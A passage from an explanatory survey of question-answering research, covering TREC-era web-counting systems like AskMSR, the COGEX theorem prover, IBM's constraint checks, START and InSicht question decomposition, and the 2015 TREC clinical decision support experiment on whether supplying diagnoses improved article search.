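|---|---|---|---|
| MULDER | 200 from TREC 1999 | First answer correct, no supporting document | 34% |
| AskMSR | 500 from TREC 2000 | Correct answer among five, no supporting document | 61.4% |
| AskMSR | TREC 2001, official test | Correct answer among five, with support | 50.8% |
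| AskMSR | TREC 2001, official test | Correct answer among five, support ignored | 60.0% |
| Aranea | TREC 2002, official test | One exact answer, support ignored | 36.6% |

AskMSR's official mean reciprocal rank in 2001 was 0.347 counting only supported answers and 0.434 counting unsupported ones as well. The group prepared its entry in two weeks. AskMSR always put NIL in fifth place, so some of its successes were on questions with no answer in the collection. Aranea's result comes from its developers, who rescored unsupported answers because they considered supporting documents an artifact of TREC.

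MULDER's developers also measured how many words a user must read to reach a correct answer. To find answers to the same share of questions with Google alone, a user had to read 6.6 times as much. Google had a correct answer at the very top of its results for only 1% of the questions. This comparison somewhat favours MULDER, since Google was not designed to return bare answers.

Brill, Dumais and Banko, in *An Analysis of the AskMSR Question-Answering System*, removed parts of AskMSR to see what each contributed. On the 500 questions from 2000, the full system had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.507. The score fell to 0.416 without the filters and to 0.450 when keyword searches replaced the rewritten phrases. A version that only searched for keywords, counted word sequences and merged them still scored 0.338. Brill and colleagues note that only one 50-byte entry in the official 2000 test had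 been more accurate. The comparison is rough, because AskMSR did not have to find supporting documents, but it shows how much counting alone could achieve.

### How repetition replaced analysis

The same fact can be easy or hard to extract depending on its wording. Lin and Katz use the question "When did Wilt Chamberlain score 100 points?" A program can easily match it to "Wilt Chamberlain scored 100 points on March 2, 1962". Their other passage reports that Chamberlain scored 78 points in December 1961 and that his coach predicted he would get 100 someday, which he did "just a few months later", on March 2. To extract the date from this passage, a program has to connect the prediction to the later game and work out the year, but it can skip both steps if it finds the first wording.

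The more often people have written about a fact, the more likely a system is to find an easy wording of it. The TREC collection had fewer than a million documents, while search engines in 2001 covered more than two billion pages. The groups together found 25 or more newswire documents with a correct answer for only 37 of that year's questions.

Repetition also helps a program estimate which answers are right. When BBN added web answers to its 2002 system, accuracy rose from 18.6% to 28.8%. An answer was more likely to be right if it appeared often in Google's summaries, and more likely still if BBN's newswire search had found it independently.

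The web could help a system cite a passage that it could not have interpreted. For "What is the birthstone for June?", the only relevant newswire article mentions a festival of pearls during June and says that the pearl is the birthstone "for those born in that month". To extract the answer from this article, a program has to infer that "that month" means June by joining parts of the document. Only three groups found the article. Brill and colleagues list the question among those on which AskMSR did well compared with other systems, because simple rewrites worked on the web. Once a program has "pearl" from elsewhere, it can find the article by searching for the word. So a correct answer with a difficult supporting document is not good evidence that the system made an inference.

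Later improvements in search engines made part of this method unnecessary. *Web-based Question Answering* (2015) tried AskMSR's approach again on old TREC questions and found that rewriting the question no longer mattered, but deeper analysis of the questions and search results still did.

### What counting could not find

Repetition does not help with facts that few people have written about. The TREC collection contained the answer to "How much did Mercury spend on advertising in 1993?", but MULDER's developers searched with Google for about half an hour without finding it. For such questions, the web has no advantage over a newswire archive, and a program again has to interpret whatever wording it finds.

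Counting also means that the program takes the most common answer as correct. Lin and Katz admit that this occasionally produced "very comical responses". If most pages credited Otto Brandt with the paper clip, he would have the highest total in the example, however reliable the few pages about Halvorsen were. Pages that copy from each other make this worse, because the program counts each copy separately.

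An answer can also be popular because it fits a slightly different question. Asked for the second man on the moon, Aranea might answer "Neil Armstrong", and for the third tallest peak "Mt. Everest", because it gave little weight to common words like "second" and "third". AskMSR named Tony Knowles, the governor of Alaska in 2001, but the newswire supported Steve Cowper, the governor in 1989. The right answer is probably somewhere on the web in these cases, but the program has to recognize which pages meet the condition in the question.

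Web counts could make a system less accurate if it used them badly. The University of Amsterdam's 2007 system answered 9.2% of factoid questions correctly without its final re-ranking by web frequency, and 7.2% with it. The problem was probably the re-ranking step, which the developers said gave erratic results. In their later tests, which did not take supporting documents into account, word sequences from the web were the best of the system's six sources of answers.

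A different limit applies to conclusions that nobody has written down. Abney and colleagues suggested that a program could answer "How many times has the Fed raised interest rates this year?" by finding the date of each increase and counting the dates. None of the three web systems combined answers like this. If no page gives the total, it will not be among the word sequences, even if many pages report the individual increases. Aranea would even have rejected a correctly calculated total, because its last step discarded any answer that did not appear in the text it had collected. This step was meant to catch nonsense that earlier steps had put together.

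AskMSR's error analysis suggests that such questions were rare at TREC. Its developers judged that only 12% of its failures in 2000 were beyond the method, or about 23 of the 500 questions. More failures came from missing units, such as "mph" in an answer about a car's speed, or from facts that had changed since the newswire articles appeared. The 12% depends on the developers' estimate of what minor changes could fix, so it may be too low. But if it is roughly right, a group could improve its TREC score much more by repairing its filters than by working on inference.

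## How far did attempts to add inference get?

The most accurate system at TREC 2002, from Language Computer Corporation in Texas, included a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical formulas. In the same period, IBM checked candidate answers against a store of everyday facts and against the answers to other questions, and MIT's START system split complex questions into simpler ones. Some question-answering systems of the time could therefore infer, but most of them used inference to choose between answers that some passage already stated, and much of the theorem prover's work was matching different wordings.

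### From sentences to logic

Moldovan, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *COGEX*, describe the prover of that name. It ran after the usual search and extraction steps, which had already produced candidate answers with the passages they came from. The system parsed the question and each passage and translated them into lists of conditions, roughly one per word. Slightly simplified, the list for "Which company created the Internet browser Mosaic?" is

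$$\text{organization}(x) \wedge \text{company}(x) \wedge \text{create}(e, x, y) \wedge \text{Internet}(y) \wedge \text{browser}(y) \wedge \text{Mosaic}(y)$$

where *x* is the company, *y* is Mosaic and *e* is the act of creating.

The creator always comes before the thing created in "create", so the formula keeps information that a keyword search loses. The made-up sentence says that Clara Whitlock invented the stapler and never used a paper clip. Its logical form lists her as the inventor of the stapler only, so the prover could not derive from it that she invented the paper clip.

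To test a passage, COGEX assumes the opposite of the claim to be proved, in this case that no company created Mosaic. It combines this assumption with the passage and a set of axioms. If they lead to a contradiction, the assumption must be false, and the organization that caused the contradiction is the answer.

### Axioms from a dictionary

Passages often use different words from the question, so the prover needs axioms to connect the two. Most of these axioms came from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning and links each group to more general terms, more specific terms and parts. The developers translated more than 50,000 WordNet definitions into logic. For instance, the definition of "sport" became the axiom that a sport is an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition. This gave COGEX far more axioms than TACITUS, SRI's reasoning program, had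 at MUC-3.

The company's software selected the relevant rules by looking for lexical chains, which are paths of related words between the question and the passage. The table shows chains that Moldovan and colleagues give for four TREC 2002 questions.

| Question | What the passage reports | Main part of the chain | Does the answer follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was the internal combustion engine invented? | Someone built the first one in 1867 | invent → create → build | Yes, if building the first one counts as inventing it |
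| What is the deepest lake in America? | Rangers at Crater Lake closed a trail to "the nation's deepest lake" | America → country → nation | Yes, if "the nation" is the United States |
| What is the legal age to vote in Argentina? | Voting is mandatory for Argentines over 18 | legal → rule → mandatory | Only if nobody younger may vote |
| What year did Marco Polo travel to Asia? | He returned in 1292 from travels that included Sumatra | Sumatra → Indonesia → Southeast Asia → Asia; travel → return | No: 1292 is the year he came back |

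The Sumatra chain adds a geographical fact missing from the passage, so it uses background knowledge, which belongs to the fourth step on the scale from matching to inference. Most of the other links only match one wording to another.

A chain is also weaker than a logical rule. According to Moldovan and colleagues, its words are related in topic, but one doesn't necessarily imply another. For example, the path from "invent" to "build" goes up to a more general word and then down to a different specific one. A path of the same shape would connect "cat" to "dog", although being a cat doesn't imply being a dog.

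WordNet also has little information about phrasing, so the developers wrote what they called NLP (natural language processing) axioms. One type lets "in" stand for "into", so that a passage about where the Colorado River "flowed in" can answer a question about what it flows into. Another treats a corner of Wyoming as Wyoming when the question asks for a location. Some of these axioms were unreliable. For a question about the tallest redwood, the program could assume that a quantity in the passage belonged to the redwood, even if the two were not close together. Proofs that used such an axiom received a lower score.

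### When a proof failed

If COGEX found no proof, it could relax the question, for example by dropping a condition. "How far is Yaroslavl from Moscow?" contains "from", but the passage describes Yaroslavl as a city 250 miles north of Moscow. Without the condition for "from", the proof succeeds.

The program could also stop requiring that two conditions concern the same thing. This compensated for parser mistakes, such as attaching an object to the wrong verb, but it weakened the main advantage of using logic. If the thing Whitlock invented no longer has to be the paper clip, her sentence fits the question again, because it mentions an inventor and a paper clip.

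Each relaxation lowered the proof's score, and COGEX abandoned a candidate when the score fell below a threshold. It then ranked the remaining candidates by score. Lowering a proof's score for dropping a condition is much like penalizing it for an unproved assumption, as TACITUS did. The abstract of the company's 2003 entry, in NIST's proceedings for that year, describes the prover's output as "abductive justifications".

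COGEX had less text to process than TACITUS because faster methods had already selected passages for each question. SRI had once planned a similar division of work between FASTUS and TACITUS.

### The Mosaic proof

The passage for the question about Mosaic describes "a program called Mosaic, developed by the National Center for Supercomputing Applications" (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. According to the passage, Mosaic is gaining popularity as an easy way to search parts of the Internet. The table shows how COGEX derives each condition in the question.

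| Condition | How COGEX derives it | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| *y* is Mosaic | The passage names it | No rule needed |
| *y* is an Internet browser | Anything called Mosaic is an Internet browser | The wording of the question |
| NCSA created *y* | NCSA developed it; whoever develops something makes it; whoever makes something creates it | WordNet definitions |
| NCSA is an organization | Its name is on record as that of an organization | Recognition of named entities |
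| NCSA is a company | Any organization is a company | A rule that links "company" to the expected answer type |

All the conditions now hold, which contradicts the assumption that no company created Mosaic. The proof succeeds, and NCSA moves to first place among the candidates.

The chain from "develop" to "make" to "create" is the only part of the proof that uses the dictionary. It does the same job as the rules FASTUS used to match different wordings. The rules in this chain, as printed in the paper, don't distinguish between the senses of "develop", so they would let the prover derive that a patient who developed a fever had created it.

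A human reader would probably infer that Mosaic is a browser from the description of how people use it. COGEX does not use that description. It builds a rule from the phrase "Internet browser Mosaic" in the question, on the assumption that a text may shorten the full name to its last word. This is usually a good guess, but the rule would also wrongly classify other kinds of mosaic, such as a Roman floor mosaic, as Internet browsers.

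The rule about companies is false in general, and it is false here because NCSA is a research centre at a university. Moldovan and colleagues describe the rule as a substitute for more refined name recognition, since their program could identify an organization but not its type. The error helps in this case because the question wrongly presupposes that a company created Mosaic, and a stricter program would have rejected the answer that the developers counted as correct. In questions where the distinction matters, the same rule would let the prover accept a ministry or an army as a company.

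All the facts in the proof come from one sentence, and those of its rules that are true only connect different wordings. The proof therefore counts as matching, the first step of the scale, even though a theorem prover carried it out. The system did not infer what kind of program Mosaic was, which is the one inference a careful reader would make.

### What the prover added in 2002

The system tried the prover on every TREC 2002 question and used its other methods when the proof failed.

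| Part of the system | Questions answered correctly | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 415 | 83.0% |
| System without the prover | 317 | 63.4% |
| Prover, including questions the rest of the system also answered | 206 | 41.2% |
| Prover only | 98 | 19.6% |

Moldovan and colleagues report that the prover improved their system by 30.9%. This is a relative figure. The prover added 98 answers to the 317 the system got without it, a gain of 19.6 percentage points. That is still a large gain, far more than BBN got from its grammatical check the same year. But even without the prover, Moldovan's system would have beaten the runner-up.

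NIST's assessors determined the total of 415, but the other figures are the developers' own. The 317 and the 98 add up to 415, so either the prover never replaced a right answer with a wrong one, or the developers did not count the cases where it did. If they left such cases out, the true gain was smaller.

They also do not break down the 98 questions by what the proof required. Some proofs may have depended on facts such as the location of Sumatra, and others on synonyms or on distinguishing a subject from an object. The published examples suggest that wording was the more common problem, as does the developers' statement that most failures came from a lack of linguistic axioms, which relate one phrasing to another. A lack of axioms had also held back TACITUS at MUC-3.

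The 98 extra answers are good evidence that logical analysis could improve a question-answering system, but weaker evidence of inference in the sense used here, because COGEX compared the question with only one passage at a time. It could add background knowledge but could not combine documents.

### IBM's check for impossible numbers

IBM gave its system a way to reject absurd answers, such as a weight of 300 tons for a grey wolf. The example comes from Chu-Carroll, Ferrucci and colleagues (2003), in *Hybridization in Question Answering Systems*. They used Cyc, a large knowledge base of everyday facts and rules, to check numerical answers. Given the type of number, its subject and a proposed answer, the checker returned one of three verdicts:

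- "In range" meant that the answer was within 10% of Cyc's own value, and it raised the system's confidence in the answer.
- "Out of range" eliminated the answer, and the system tried its next candidate.
- "Don't know" had no effect.

For the question "What is the population of Maryland?", the system's first choice was 50,000. That number came from an article about nutria, a large rodent, in a sentence that seems to match the question perfectly: "Maryland's population is 50,000 and growing rapidly". Cyc's figure for Maryland's population ruled out 50,000, and the system returned 5.1 million instead.

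Rejecting 50,000 required inference with background knowledge, since no passage states that the number is wrong, but the reasoning consists of one comparison. Cyc allowed the system to reject the answer without understanding what the article was about. The system could also have rejected it by connecting the sentence to the rest of the article, which is the second step on the scale. Chu-Carroll and colleagues mention this as future work.

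Even if Cyc had a figure for the population, the system still needed the newswire, because TREC required a supporting document. Articles express a population in many ways, so a search for 5,296,486, then the latest figure for Maryland, would miss "5.1 million" and "5.3 million". It was easier to collect numbers from the articles first and then compare them with Cyc's figure.

The effect on the TREC score was tiny. Chu-Carroll, Prager and colleagues (2002), in *A Multi-Strategy and Multi-Source Approach to Question Answering*, report that the system called the checker for only 3 of the 500 questions, and that Cyc had information about just one of them, the population of Maryland. Accuracy rose by one question, from 35.6% to 35.8%. The reasoning was simple enough to work, but the system failed to recognize several other questions that were suitable for a check.

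After the evaluation, IBM extended the checker to 16 of the same 500 questions. It rejected 122 candidate answers, all of them wrong. But it put only one more right answer in first place, because removing wrong candidates helps only if the right one is also on the list. The checker was less reliable at confirming answers. Three of the seven first-place answers it approved were wrong, since a wrong number can happen to be close to the right one.

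### When did Leonardo paint the Mona Lisa?

IBM's researchers noticed that when their system's first answer was wrong, the right one was often further down its list. *Question Answering using Constraint Satisfaction* (Prager, Chu-Carroll and Czuba, 2004) describes a way to find it by using related questions, called QA-by-Dossier-with-Constraints. For "When did Leonardo da Vinci paint the Mona Lisa?", the related questions were when he was born and when he died. Here are the system's five best answers to each question, with its confidence in brackets.

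| Rank | Painted | Born | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000 (0.64) | 1452 (0.66) | 1519 (0.99) |
| 2 | 1988 (0.43) | 1519 (0.12) | 1989 (0.98) |
| 3 | 1911 (0.34) | 1920 (0.04) | 1452 (0.96) |
| 4 | 1503 (0.31) | 1987 (0.04) | 1988 (0.60) |
| 5 | 1490 (0.30) | 1501 (0.04) | 1990 (0.60) |

By itself, the original question would have produced the answer 2000. But the developers had written down a few facts about human lives: nobody paints before the age of seven or after death, and nobody lives past 100. As a formula,

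$$\text{born} + 7 \le \text{painted} \le \text{died} \le \text{born} + 100$$

The system rules out 2000 because all the proposed death dates are earlier, and 1911 because no proposed birth date fits. A painting date of 1988 is possible if Leonardo was born in 1920 and died in 1989, and the three confidence values add up to 1.45. If he was born in 1452 and died in 1519, he could have painted the Mona Lisa in 1503, for a total of 1.96, or in 1490, for a total of 1.95. The system therefore answers 1503. Prager and colleagues found that exactly how the values were combined did not seem to matter much.

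This method uses both the third and the fourth steps, because the three dates can come from different documents and the limits on human life are background knowledge. It is a clearer case of inference than the Mosaic proof, because the system has to combine several facts to reject 1988 and no passage has to state that 1988 is impossible.

The system could also check an answer by reversing the question. If it proposed Sacramento as the capital of California, it would then search for the state whose capital is Sacramento. This second search returns different documents because it looks for a state instead of a city. In a separate study by the same group, such checks raised precision from 43% to 95%, while recall fell by 30%.

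### The test on 57 artists

Prager and colleagues measured the effect of constraints with questions about 57 people in the creative arts. For each person, their system searched for the years of birth and death and a list of works, then for the date and creator of each work. The table compares its answers with and without constraints.

| Version | Answers given | Correct | Recall | Precision | F-score |
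|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without constraints | 1,671 | 517 | 55.4% | 30.9% | 39.6% |
| With constraints | 1,417 | 813 | 87.1% | 57.3% | 69.1% |

The system gave 296 more correct answers even though it gave fewer answers overall. Discarding doubtful works cannot produce new correct answers, so the increase must have come from changing dates.

However, some of the new answers may not have been dates. The system could replace a date with NIL, which passed every constraint automatically and counted as correct when the articles did not give the date. The results do not separate these cases from cases where the system found the right year, as it did for the Mona Lisa. Prager and colleagues also acknowledge their answer key may have missed some facts, so the recall figures are upper limits.

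The test suited the method well because every question was about a person's life, so one set of hand-written constraints covered them all. The group went through the 500 TREC 2002 questions by hand and found that these or similar constraints would apply to at most 92 (18%). Reversed questions could help with about 79%, but they check an answer without adding knowledge about the world.

The constraints could also be wrong. The rule that nobody produces a work after death would reject the publication date of Kafka's *The Trial*, which appeared the year after he died. Telling apart people with the same name was a more serious problem. When the group asked about Ian Anderson, the singer of Jethro Tull, the articles also mentioned an executive of the US Figure Skating Association, a writer for *New Scientist* and several other Ian Andersons. Constraints can't produce a coherent biography if the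 dates belong to different people. Prager and colleagues had hoped to avoid much of the difficulty of language processing, but concluded that some of those problems remained.

### START and the capital of Kenya

COGEX, Cyc and the constraints all helped a system choose an answer that a passage already contained. But a question such as "What is the population of the capital of Kenya?" may require combining two sources, one that names Nairobi as the capital and another that gives Nairobi's population.

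MIT's START system could find the population of the capital of Kenya by splitting the question in two. START had been on the web since December 1993, according to MIT CSAIL, which runs it. Katz, Felshin and Borchardt (2006) explain in *Syntactic Decomposition for Complex Question Answering* that START used a question's grammar to decide where to split it. A complete branch of the parse tree, such as "the capital of Kenya", can become a separate question. START puts the answer, Nairobi, back into the original question and then looks up the city's population.

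The order of the parts can change the answer. For "Who was the third Republican president?", a program has to list the Republican presidents first and then take the third, Rutherford Hayes. If it began with "the third president", it would find Thomas Jefferson, who held office decades before the Republican Party existed. (Katz and colleagues say John Adams, but he was the second president.)

START also took account of which facts its sources contained. When a user asked for the density of the largest moon of the biggest planet, looking first for "the largest moon of the biggest planet" as a single fact was more efficient. If no source had that fact, START could find the biggest planet and then that planet's largest moon.

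START combined documents, the third step on the scale, when it joined a source that names the capital with another that gives its population. It also chained answers, which belongs to the fourth step along with background knowledge, because it used the answer to one question in the next. This contradicts the claim that systems of the time could not chain facts. However, people had attached sentences to START's sources describing what each one contained, and START matched questions to those descriptions, so it did not have to find the facts in open newswire. Katz and Lin (2003), in *Organizing and Accessing a Comprehensive Knowledge Base Using the World Wide Web*, describe a companion program, Omnibase, that made many web databases usable as if they were one. START was therefore closer to LUNAR, the moon-rock system of the 1970s, than to a typical TREC system. Katz and colleagues give no accuracy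 figures for the split questions.

### Splitting questions over ordinary text

InSicht, a German system from the University of Hagen, applied the same idea to a large text collection. *Semantic Decomposition for Question Answering* (Hartrumpf, 2008) tested it on 996 German questions from CLEF, a European series of evaluations similar to TREC. For "Who was US president when the Vietnam war ended?", InSicht first searched for when the war ended, found April 1975, and then searched for who was president in that month.

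The program could also have listed the presidents and checked each one against the end of the war. Hartrumpf preferred to find the date first because texts about history and politics more often give a year than describe one event in relation to another. A good way to split a question therefore depends on how people write as well as on logic.

InSicht could also answer some "how many" questions by searching for the items and counting the results. For example, it could search for the names of the countries that belonged to the European Union in 1994 and count them. This is the third step, combining documents, but it was practical only for short lists. Hartrumpf expected the method to work for the German federal states but not for the members of the United Nations.

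The program did not split every question that seemed to have several parts. If it split a question asking for a German communist politician, it might find one Müller who was a politician in Germany and another who was a communist in Switzerland, and combine them into one person. Hartrumpf considered such splits too dangerous until the program could track people's identities across texts. IBM had the same problem with Ian Anderson.

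Hartrumpf judged that about 16% of the CLEF questions, or roughly 158, could benefit from splitting. The table shows the number of correct answers with and without splitting.

| Kind of question | Without splitting | With splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Could benefit from splitting | 25 | 43 |
| Other questions | 314 | 314 |
| All 996 questions | 339 | 357 |

Splitting questions increased the number of correct answers to suitable questions by 72%. Overall accuracy rose only from 34.0% to 35.8%, a gain that was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. CLEF's organizers had favoured questions that a single sentence could answer, so few questions suited the method. Even with splitting, InSicht correctly answered only about 27% of the suitable questions, compared with about 37% of the others. The program could chain two answers, but it often failed to find one of them or did not recognize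 that it should split the question.

In principle, a theorem prover given all the facts in a collection could make such chains unnecessary, deriving who was president at the end of the Vietnam War in as many steps as needed. Hartrumpf objected that the CLEF collection contained about 1.7 billion relations between concepts, far more than standard provers could handle. COGEX avoided this problem by examining one passage at a time, but it could not then use a fact from another article. InSicht split the question, so it could search the whole collection for each missing fact and still reason about only a few sentences.

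## What could systems extract from medical text?

In 2015 TREC gave research groups short descriptions of 30 patients and asked for journal articles that would help a doctor diagnose or treat them. After the groups submitted their results, the organizers released the diagnosis for 20 of the patients, and the groups could search again. Doctors often have to infer a diagnosis from symptoms and test results, so comparing the two sets of scores gives a rough idea of how much the systems lost by not being able to do this.

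This was a test of search, like most of TREC's medical tasks. Systems returned passages, articles or patient records, and a person still had to find the answer in them.

### What the medical tasks asked for

| TREC task | Years | Request | What a system returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics | 2006–2007 | A biologist's question | Passages from journal articles |
| Medical Records | 2011–2012 | A type of patient needed for a study | Hospital visits |
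| Clinical Decision Support | 2014–2016 | A patient's case and a kind of question | Journal articles |
| LiveQA, medical questions | 2017 | A health question from the public | A written answer |
| Clinical Trials | 2021–2023 | A description of a patient | Trials the patient might be able to join |
| BioGen | From 2024 | A biomedical question | A written answer with cited articles |

The 2006 Genomics task had 28 questions and 162,259 full-text articles. Programs generally scored low on finding passages and somewhat higher on finding the right documents, which suggests that they were better at finding a useful article than at picking out the relevant part.

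In 2007 each question asked for a list of items of one type, such as genes. NIST assessed how relevant a system's passages were, how many of the items they covered and how many relevant documents the system had found. Almost no passage contained a complete list, so a good response had to draw on several. But systems did not have to name the items, because the judges compiled the lists from the passages they considered relevant.

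In 2007, the US National Library of Medicine tried to extract exact answers. One of its programs looked for relations between the things named in the question and possible answers, then returned the passages that contained those relations. It did no better than the library's other method, which merged the results of several search engines.

For the Medical Records task, systems searched anonymized reports from the University of Pittsburgh for patients who would suit a study. NIST treated all the reports from one hospital stay as a single document, so a system could use an ordinary search to find a disease mentioned in one report and a drug mentioned in another. Twenty-four groups took part in the task's second and last year (Voorhees and Hersh, 2012, *Overview of the TREC 2012 Medical Records Track*).

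In the Clinical Trials task, a word that appeared in both the trial and the patient's description could count against a match. Trials list conditions that exclude patients, so if "diabetes" is on that list and in the patient's description, the patient cannot take part.

Only LiveQA and BioGen required systems to answer in words. BioGen also requires systems to cite articles for what they write, a stricter version of TREC's old rule that a factoid answer needed a supporting document. A written answer can contain many statements, and an article on the right subject may not support the statement that cites it.

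### How clinical text differs from newswire

One sample case from TREC (2015) describes a 21-year-old woman with joint pain and a rash. The organizers wrote each case as both a full description and a short summary, and the two often express the same finding differently.

| Full description | Summary |
|---|---|
| A rash mainly on the bridge of her nose and her cheeks | Butterfly-shaped facial rash |
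| Malaise | Fatigue |
| Urine positive for protein | Proteinuria |
| Anti-dsDNA | Anti-double-stranded DNA |

A medical dictionary can expand the abbreviation and supply the technical term for protein in the urine. It is less likely to help with the rash, because people can describe where it is in many ways. The patient has lupus, but neither version of the case contains the word "lupus".

Clinical notes also mention many things that the patient does not have. If a system searches for patients with pneumonia and ignores negation, it will return everyone whose report contains "no evidence of pneumonia". To prevent this, developers wrote rules that look for particular phrases and change the status of the findings next to them. They could write similar rules for relatives' illnesses and for the patient's past illnesses. The table shows where these simple rules work and fail. The first four examples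 are invented, and the last two come from another of TREC's sample cases, a woman with bipolar disorder.

| Text | What a simple rule concludes | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of pneumonia" | The patient does not have pneumonia | Yes |
| "No evidence of pneumonia but a persistent cough" | No pneumonia and no cough, unless the rule stops at "but" | Only if it stops |
| "The scan does not rule out pneumonia" | "Not" means there is no pneumonia | No, it is still possible |
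| "Her mother had breast cancer" | The cancer is a relative's | Yes |
| "Her family tells her that she is increasingly irritable" | "Family" means a relative is irritable | No, the patient is |
| "A history of bipolar disorder" | "History of" means the illness is over | No, she still has it |

NegEx, a widely used program from 2001, has separate lists of phrases that begin a negation, end one or only look like one. Longer lists fix many of the errors in the table, but the last error is harder to fix. A history of pneumonia usually means that the patient has recovered, while a history of bipolar disorder usually means that the patient still has it. To tell these cases apart, a program needs information about which illnesses last.

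Once a system recognizes a negated finding, it also has to decide what to do with it. According to the 2015 proceedings from NIST, a group from Luxembourg simplified its searches by removing negation and information about the patient. Removing negation avoids false matches, but it can also discard evidence, because doctors use negative findings to rule out diseases.

### Matching concepts instead of words

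The main resource for matching medical wording was the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a very large list of biomedical concepts. Each concept has an identifier, a preferred name and at least one type, such as "disease or syndrome" or "virus". A program can match "malaise" in a case to a synonym in an article by replacing both words with the same identifier.

In *Concept-based Information Retrieval for Clinical Case Summaries*, Stöber, Heale and colleagues (2015) used a program called MedTagger to find medical concepts in text. In an earlier evaluation that counted partial matches, 94% of the concepts it found were right, and it found 77% of those it should have. Their example is a sentence about the genetics of strabismus, or misaligned eyes, which mentions an inherited disorder called "congenital fibrosis of the extraocular muscles". MedTagger finds four concepts in the sentence: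 strabismus, fibroses, extraocular muscle and muscles. It recognizes most of the words in the disorder's name but doesn't identify the disorder itself.

Some dictionaries also arrange concepts from general to specific. The National Library of Medicine labels articles with subject headings called MeSH, in which "Umbilical Arteries" comes under "Umbilical Cord". D'hondt, Grau and Zweigenbaum (2015), in *LIMSI @ 2015 Clinical Decision Support Track*, gave each article the more general headings too, with lower weights. A search for the cord could then find an article on the arteries, though an article labelled with the cord itself would rank higher. Only 59% of the articles already had headings, and the group used an automatic indexer to raise this to 87%.

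Concept matching links different wordings of the same thing, which is the first step of the scale. It can connect "lupus" to other names for lupus but does not connect a rash and protein in the urine to lupus.

### The 2015 experiment

The Clinical Decision Support track began in 2014. Roberts, Simpson and colleagues report that it received more than 100 submissions for 30 cases that year, which led to over 37,000 relevance judgments. For 2015 the organizers kept the same collection of 733,138 articles and wrote 30 new cases. Ten were about the patient's diagnosis, ten about suitable tests and ten about treatment.

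The first search, task A, used only the description or the summary. For task B, the organizers added the diagnosis to the 20 test and treatment cases, but not to the other ten, because it was the answer. Groups could enter either task or both, and 36 groups submitted 178 sets of results. NIST's *TREC 2015 Clinical Decision Support Task B Runs* (2015) lists 75 of these for task B.

A system could return a ranked list of up to 1,000 articles per case. Medical librarians and physicians judged the highest-ranked ones as definitely relevant, potentially relevant or definitely not relevant. To be relevant, an article had to be about the right disease and also help with the question. For a treatment case, it had to be useful for choosing a treatment.

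The main score rewards systems for putting the best articles first. In a common form, it starts from the sum

$$\sum_{i} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $g_i$ is the grade of the article in position *i*, say 2 for definitely relevant, 1 for potentially relevant and 0 for irrelevant. Dividing by the sum for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1, called normalized discounted cumulative gain. Suppose a system returns one article of each grade, and no others are relevant. If it puts the definitely relevant article first and the irrelevant one second, it scores 0.95. If it puts the irrelevant article first and the definitely relevant one last, it scores 0.62. TREC used an estimated version of this measure, because the assessors could judge only a small part of the collection.

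### Scores with and without the diagnosis

Wayne State University had the highest score without the diagnosis, 0.311. East China Normal University reached 0.382 with the diagnosis. These are different systems, so comparing entries from the same group is more informative. The scores in the table come from NIST's *Results*.

| Group and method | Without the diagnosis | With the diagnosis | Difference |
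|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech, terms from a first search | 0.261 | 0.320 | +0.059 |
| Virginia Tech, UMLS synonyms | 0.209 | 0.270 | +0.061 |
| Virginia Tech, personalized PageRank | 0.200 | 0.249 | +0.049 |
| Stöber and colleagues, diagnosis guessed by web search, then supplied | 0.179 | 0.280 | +0.100 |
| Stöber and colleagues, diagnosis by physicians, then supplied | 0.293 | 0.326 | +0.033 |
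| D’hondt and colleagues, words of the summary, then also the diagnosis and its synonyms | 0.164 | 0.330 | +0.166 |
| Oregon Health & Science University, manual searches | 0.186 | 0.188 | +0.002 |

The Virginia Tech entries are probably the cleanest comparison, since the group appears to have used the same three methods both times. Their average scores over all 30 cases rose by 23% to 29%, but only 20 of the cases came with a diagnosis. If the other ten scored the same both times, the average gain on those 20 was 1.5 times the overall gain, an increase in score of 0.07 to 0.09.

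Other entries changed in more than one way. D'hondt and colleagues doubled their score, but they added synonyms from UMLS along with the diagnosis. For the ten cases without an official diagnosis, they added one that their program had guessed. The score of Stöber and colleagues' best system fell from 0.302 to 0.220. That system had combined physicians' diagnoses with machine learning, but for task B the group changed how it ranked the articles and stopped using the physicians' diagnoses for the ten diagnosis cases. One entry from Athens University of Economics and Business had the same scores in both tasks on every measure, so it evidently ignored the diagnosis.

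Thirty cases is also a small sample. Stöber and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between their three methods on the main score in either task, even though the scores ranged from 0.179 to 0.302 in task A. Much of the result in any single row of the table may therefore be due to chance. But scores also rose for most of the other groups that entered both tasks, which chance is unlikely to explain.

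### How much of the gain was inference?

According to NIST, the organizers expected the diagnosis to help in two ways. It would add information if the case description did not state it, and otherwise it would show which of the description's many words mattered most. Only the added information replaces an inference the system would otherwise have to make, and the scores combine the two effects.

The entries from Stöber and colleagues help separate inference from the rest of the task. In task A, physicians read the cases and proposed their own diagnoses, and the search based on these scored 0.293. Replacing them with the official diagnoses in the 20 test and treatment cases added only 0.033. The official diagnoses added 0.100 to the group's automatic method, which had guessed a diagnosis from the web. We would expect this if the automatic method's main weakness was that it could not diagnose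 patients, although the two methods also searched in different ways.

The same explanation might fit the manual searches from Oregon. If the people who wrote them had already worked out the diagnosis, receiving it would have helped little. But the searches scored low both with and without the diagnosis, and the group's automatic entry gained only 0.016, so perhaps the group's methods made poor use of it.

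The gain could also understate the value of inference, because many systems could pick up the diagnosis without inferring it. They ran a first search, took terms from the best articles and added them to a second search. A search for a butterfly-shaped rash and protein in the urine is likely to return articles on lupus, so the second search may include the word "lupus". The web systems similarly used repetition to avoid difficult passages. Johns Hopkins University used such feedback in a general-purpose system and scored up to 0.267 without being given the diagnosis, higher than Virginia Tech's methods based on medical synonyms.

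The experiment also left out the ten cases that asked for a diagnosis. A group from Philips Research reported in the NIST proceedings that its system did worse on these than on most of the test and treatment questions, and concluded that "diagnostic inferencing" may matter most for accuracy. The comparison is only suggestive, because the patients were different and their cases may have been harder.

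Once a system had the diagnosis, the rest of the case contributed little. D'hondt and colleagues' search scored 0.351 using the diagnosis and the type of question, and 0.344 when they added subject headings from the full description. With the headings, the search found more relevant articles overall but ranked fewer of them near the top.

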